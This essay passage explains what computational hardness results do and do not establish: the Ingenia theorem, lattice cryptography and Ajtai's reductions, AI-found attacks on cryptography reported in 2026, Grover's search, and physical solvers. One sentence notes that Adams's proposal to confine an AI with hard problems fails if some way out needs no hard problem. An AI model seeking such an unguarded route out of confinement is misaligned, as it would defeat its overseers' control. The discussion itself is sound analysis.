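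Like Blum and Rivest's theorem, the Ingenia theorem limits the size of the solution. Hirahara's result applies to programs only slightly longer than the shortest one that works, but Ingenia could use a much longer one. Hirahara noted that a modest extension of the result to longer programs would rule out Heuristica, the world in which NP problems are hard only in the worst case, which theorists have not managed to do. A defender can reply that in 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that if certain codes are secure, some simple classes of rules are unlearnable however long the learner's program is. The size limit can therefore be dropped by assuming that those codes are secure, but the rules come from cryptography, and nobody has shown that human behavior resembles them.

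### What a sound theorem would need

Van Rooij and colleagues count even a tiny advantage over chance as success, so they avoid one of the four common errors in the hardness argument, which is to count only exact optimality. They also partly avoid the error of treating worst cases as typical, because they measure success on average over situations. But they then assume that the human distribution of situations is as hard as the worst one, which repeats the error with distributions instead of individual situations.

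The paper's most serious error is to treat the formal problem as the actual task. Van Rooij described this overgeneralization in 2015. A problem that covers all efficient distributions can be intractable even when the part that concerns people is easy. The paper also treats an asymptotic result as a limit at a fixed size when it predicts what engineers will fail to do within a few decades. Such a forecast requires two numbers that the theorem doesn't contain and the paper doesn't estimate: how many bits describe a human situation, and how many steps the best learning method takes at that size.

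A sound theorem would first have to specify which distributions count. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if a finite set of tasks can be weighted in any way, an agent's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task, because all the weight can go there. An agent that scores 95 percent on nine tasks and 10 percent on the tenth therefore has a guaranteed average of 10 percent. The paper concludes that a coherent claim about general intelligence must name a distribution of tasks or limit the choice to a structured set of distributions.

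For learning from people, the theorem would need to cover a family of distributions broader than a single distribution but narrower than all efficient ones, such as the family covering all the languages and customs that a human community could have. A single distribution is too narrow because a method could have the answer built in, and the set of all efficient distributions is too broad. The proof would have to establish that the hard instances belong to the chosen family and stay hard for a learner designed for that family.

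There is good reason to doubt that anyone could prove this about language, because children learn whichever human language they grow up with in a few years. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain already runs a fast method for learning any human language. The tractable cognition thesis supports the same conclusion, because language learning is one of the abilities it covers. A defender could reply that evolution gave children the right biases and that engineers will never find them. That may be true, but the Ingenia theorem does not support it, because the theorem assumes that Ingenia can use any learning method, including the one in a child's brain, without counting the work of finding it.

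## What hardness results do establish

Hardness theorems do limit every agent, however intelligent, but each limit has conditions. The most general one is this:

> If P ≠ NP, no agent has a polynomial-time method that is exactly right on every instance of an NP-hard problem.

### Learned, evolved and combined methods

The limit applies to trained neural networks, and to brains if a computer can simulate them efficiently. It also applies to combinations of methods. If a person, a neural network and a SAT solver each take polynomial time and exchange results a polynomial number of times, the combined system also takes polynomial time, so the theorem applies to it.

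If developers could train a network for inputs of size n in polynomial time, training and running it would together be a fast method, which the theorem rules out. (Training usually involves random numbers, so strictly one must also assume that NP-hard problems have no fast randomized methods.) But if training can take any amount of time, as evolution could, and only the finished system has to be fast, P ≠ NP is not enough, because the system could contain knowledge that took exponential time to collect. One must then assume that no polynomial-size store of knowledge makes SAT easy. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, this is true if the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, so it is nearly as safe an assumption as P ≠ NP.

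An agent can avoid wrong answers by saying "yes" only when it has found and checked a solution, and "no" only when it has a proof that none exists. But it must then sometimes say "I don't know" or take a very long time.

Someone with a copy of a fast program can also make it reveal its own failures. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed this in 2005. In a simple version, program A takes a formula and returns either a satisfying assignment or "none found":

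1. Write the claim "some satisfiable formula of size n defeats A" as a formula F. This is possible because A is fast, so a formula of reasonable size can describe everything A does.
2. Give F to A.
3. If A returns a satisfying assignment, that assignment spells out a formula that defeats A.
4. If A returns "none found" although the claim is true, F itself defeats A.

If P ≠ NP, then for infinitely many input sizes, a rival with an agent's program and somewhat more computing time than the agent uses can find some of the agent's worst cases. To exploit them, the rival still has to make the agent face them.

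### The cost of a guarantee

Suppose a machine's controller has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and the manufacturer wants to know whether it ever gives a dangerous command. If 3,000 random tests produce no failure, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But the inputs have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, and if only one of them causes a failure, random tests would almost certainly miss it.

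The manufacturer needs a proof to rule out even one failure. "No input makes this controller fail" is the same kind of claim as "no assignment makes this formula true", and nobody knows a method that always gives short proofs of such claims. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that for a common type of neural network, deciding whether any input in a given range leads to a given bad output is NP-complete. So if P ≠ NP, no fast method can answer this question for every such network, even if most of the networks work well nearly all the time.

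P ≠ NP rules out a fast method of checking that works on every system, but a guarantee may still be feasible for a particular system, especially if engineers design it with the proof in mind. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Designing and writing its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. AI systems that write proofs may greatly reduce this effort.

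### Codes as a barrier to an intelligent adversary

In cryptography, people rely on hardness to stop an adversary who may be cleverer than they are. A common type of code uses a secret 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An adversary who tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Because each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, the user can offset a thousandfold increase in the adversary's computing power by adding ten bits, which requires very little extra computation.

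NP-hardness alone does not make a code secure. A secure code must be hard to break for almost every key its users generate, at the key size they chose, whereas an NP-hardness theorem concerns the worst instances as their size grows without limit. Reading a message in Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 code without the key seemed to require choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, which is an NP-complete problem. But the list had to contain a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, so the instances were far from typical. Adi Shamir found a fast way to break the basic version in 1982, with no consequences for P versus NP.

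P ≠ NP is necessary for most cryptography but may not be sufficient. Aaronson gives the example of pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. If they exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that they exist.

There is some evidence that factoring is *not* NP-hard. The yes-or-no version of factoring is to decide whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit, such as a million. The number's full list of prime factors is a short proof of either answer, since a computer can quickly multiply the factors together and check that each is prime. If such a problem were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most theorists doubt.

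People trust factoring-based codes because experts have looked for fast factoring methods and failed. Estimates based on such failures can be badly wrong for numbers of a fixed size. In 1977 Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA code, estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a team with about 600 volunteers factored it in eight months, using better algorithms and many computers. RSA remained usable because its users could switch to longer keys.

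### Ajtai's reductions and their limits

Lattice codes have better theoretical support. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few given arrows. With the arrows (7, 14) and (4, 9), for example, taking the first twice and subtracting the second three times gives (2, 1). That is the shortest step in this lattice, though both given arrows are much longer. Finding short steps is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method in hundreds of dimensions.

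Ajtai proved in 1996 that if some lattices are hard, then random instances of a related problem are hard too. The random problem is to find a combination of given lists of numbers, using small multipliers, that cancels out. Roughly, the proof turns a method for the random problem into a method for every lattice:

1. Take any lattice, however awkward, and some steps in it.
2. Pick random points in space and record approximately where each one lies within its cell of the lattice. If the points are spread widely enough, the records look completely random whatever the lattice is.
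3. Use the method to find a small combination of the records that cancels out.
4. Apply the same combination to the points. Because the records cancel, this yields a lattice step shorter than the ones at the start.
5. Repeat until the steps stop getting shorter.

The method only has to succeed on a noticeable fraction of random instances, since one can retry with new points. The argument resembles the earlier one about the permanent, in which random tables disguise the table of interest. Oded Regev proved a similar theorem in 2005 for a problem called learning with errors, which underlies many lattice codes.

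These theorems supply the average-case hardness that NP-hardness lacks, but they don't show that the codes are secure if P ≠ NP. Ajtai showed in 1998, using a randomized reduction, that finding the shortest step is NP-hard. The 1996 argument applies only to finding a step within some factor of the shortest, and that factor grows with the number of dimensions n. Once the factor exceeds roughly √n, the approximate problem has short evidence for both yes and no answers, as factoring does, so it is probably not NP-hard.

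The reductions in these theorems are also too loose to determine a key size. A polynomial loss doesn't matter asymptotically, but at a fixed size it can eliminate the security margin. Designers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. Many practical codes also use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns save space and time. The worst-case guarantee then covers only lattices with the same kind of pattern, on which the problems might be easier than on lattices in general.

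### AI and cryptography in late 2026

AI systems have begun to test these assumptions. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had found, in about 60 hours, a better attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based digital signature scheme. For the smallest version, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, or from nearly 600 years to less than five minutes at a billion steps per second. For the next size up, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach. The new attack takes exponential time, as the old one did, so no one could have told from its growth rate alone which versions remained safe.

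On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, of the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are two "post-quantum" standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for a fixed number of structured components, as

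> n^(O(log n)),

where n is the size of each component. This grows much more slowly than exponential time. Yet for the two standards, the new algorithm takes vastly longer than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Both standards keep n at 256. If the exponent were simply log₂ n, or 8, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ operations. According to CIRG, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few even for the smallest versions, so the exponent is really above 125.

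The standards therefore lost some theoretical support without becoming any easier to break. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but it is not yet known whether they will reduce the computation needed at n = 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, but thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, notes that NIST has already chosen a backup based on different mathematics in case lattices fail.

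Anthropic also searched for better attacks on the main unstructured lattice codes, quantum or otherwise, and found none. Some of its other findings strengthened the theory behind those codes. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the codes are secure. It is the same kind of evidence we have that factoring is hard, but it comes from a much stronger searcher.

A separate and more serious disclosure followed on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move to the post-quantum standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

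The most direct account is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some codes that protect the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by mid-2027.

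Neither company has named the affected codes. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a review of the public record, reports that one cryptographer inferred from the NSA's guidance that a widely used family of 256-bit codes is probably weak. The security firm Bitsight reads the same guidance as a checklist of what organizations should look for in their systems. Both readings are guesses. The review found no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking encryption in use. The rumors that no code is safe go far beyond what the companies or the agencies have announced.

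People have tried harder with codes than with any other task to ensure that intelligence won't help, yet AI systems have found weaknesses in some of them. These findings don't contradict any hardness theorem, because no theorem established that those codes were secure. But they are a reason not to treat the lack of a known fast method as a limit on what a better mathematician could find.

### Quantum computers

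The theorems strictly concern ordinary computers, but unusual hardware does not necessarily provide a way around them. Quantum computers are the most common suggestion, but they do not simply try all solutions at once, as Aaronson points out in the header of his blog. A quantum computer can represent every candidate at the same time, but measuring the result reveals only one, so the algorithm first has to make the right one likely.

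Lov Grover showed how to do this in 1996. Each candidate has a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability of seeing that candidate. With four candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/2, so each has a probability of 1/4. One round of Grover's method has two parts:

1. Reverse the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude. The four amplitudes are now −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and their average is 1/4.
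2. Reflect each amplitude around the average, so that an amplitude a becomes 2 × 1/4 − a. The correct candidate's amplitude becomes 1, and the others become 0.

With N candidates, Grover's quantum search algorithm starts with an amplitude of 1/√N on the correct answer and adds about 2/√N per round, so it needs a number of rounds proportional to √N to find the answer with near certainty. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it can only test candidates and has no other information about the problem.

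Grover's quantum search method takes about 2^(n/2) rounds to search 2ⁿ candidates, which doubles the number of variables that an agent can handle. This is a large gain, but the time is still exponential. For 3-SAT, Grover's method alone takes about 1.41ⁿ rounds, which is slower than good ordinary algorithms, which take about 1.3ⁿ steps. Combining the two approaches is faster than using either alone. For a 128-bit key, Grover's method needs roughly 2⁶⁴ rounds, or nearly 600,000 years at a million rounds per second. Sharing the work among a million machines speeds it up only a thousandfold. Doubling the key length cancels the quantum advantage.

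Quantum computers can exploit the structure of some problems much better than classical computers can. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, which is why governments want post-quantum cryptography. Most theorists doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, but assuming they can't is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

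### Soap films and other physical solvers

Some physical systems seem to solve hard optimization problems without computing anything. When two glass plates joined by pegs are lifted out of soapy water, a film pulls tight between the pegs. People have claimed that this film forms the shortest network of lines connecting the pegs, and finding the shortest such network is NP-hard.

In a 2005 essay, "NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality", Aaronson described trying this at home. With only a handful of pegs, the film sometimes settled into a network that was not the shortest. For example, four pegs at the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle can hold the film in either of two networks. If the middle line is parallel to the long sides, the total length is 4 + 3√3, or about 9.2. If it is parallel to the short sides, the total length is 3 + 4√3, or about 9.9. Any small change to either network makes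 it longer, so the film can stay in the second one indefinitely. With more pegs, there can be more networks that hold the film without being the shortest.

Other proposals need an impossible amount of precision or material. A device that stored a 100-bit number as a position along a one-meter rod would have to measure distances about 10¹⁵ times smaller than a proton. In 1994 Leonard Adleman found a route through seven points by using different strands of DNA to try different routes at the same time. Trying all assignments of 100 variables this way, with one 1,000-letter strand for each, would take about 700,000 tons of DNA.

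These examples don't prove that no physical process could do better. Aaronson suggested treating the impossibility of solving NP-complete problems efficiently as a physical principle, like the ban on signals faster than light. A proposed machine that violated it would deserve as much suspicion as one that sent messages into the past. The suggestion is reasonable, since the known proposals have all failed or turned out to need an exponential amount of some resource, but it is a judgment about physics and does not follow from P ≠ NP.

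### Errors in the other direction

Rules of thumb that solve many instances of a hard problem can still fail on others. Some critics of the hardness argument, encouraged by the success of SAT solvers, go too far and conclude that good rules of thumb make hardness irrelevant. Finding the key that turns a given message into a given coded text can also be written as a formula, and for a modern code that formula is smaller than many of the industrial formulas that solvers settle. Researchers have used solvers this way on deliberately weakened codes, but nobody has publicly reported success against a standard code at full strength. If rules of thumb worked on these formulas too, people could not send credit card numbers safely over the internet.

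Some tasks are impossible for a machine, however intelligent it is. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a code called the one-time pad is unbreakable even with unlimited computing power. The sender shifts each letter by a separate random amount, and only the sender and receiver have the list of shifts, called the key. "Yes", "not" and every other three-letter message are equally likely to produce a given three-letter coded message, so the code conceals everything but the length. The key must be as long as the message, stay secret and never be used again.

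Exhaustive search has physical limits too. An ordinary computer needs a small minimum amount of energy to erase a bit. Even at the temperature of deep space, erasing one bit for each possible 256-bit key would take more energy than 20 billion suns give off in their lifetimes. A machine would need a shortcut to break a code with keys of that length, and more intelligence would help only if a shortcut exists.

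But an unbreakable code doesn't make its users safe from an intelligent adversary. A spy who can't read an encrypted letter can bribe the clerk who writes it. Adams's proposal to confine an AI with hard problems has the same weakness, since it works only if every way out requires solving one of them.

People also overestimate what would follow from P = NP. In 1973 Levin described a method that finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time if P = NP. It runs every possible program in turn, gives longer programs a smaller share of the time, and checks every assignment they produce. If some program finds satisfying assignments in n² steps, Levin's method also takes n² steps, apart from a constant factor and the time for checking. But if that program is 10,000 bits long, it gets only about one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the time, so the constant is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the method is too slow to use, even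 though it runs in polynomial time.

Even a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would not efficiently solve problems that are provably outside P, such as perfect play in n-by-n chess. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow expected that an efficient algorithm would "optimize everything" and help to cure diseases. Gasarch replied that civilization would first have to survive a period without working cryptography, and he doubted that it would come through in good shape.

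Fortnow's hope is reasonable for tasks where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, such as arranging a timetable or laying out a chip. A drug is different, because researchers learn whether it works by giving it to people. The algorithm could find the simplest theory that fits the existing data about a disease and design the molecule that works best according to that theory. But if the data leave out something that matters, researchers still have to do the experiment.
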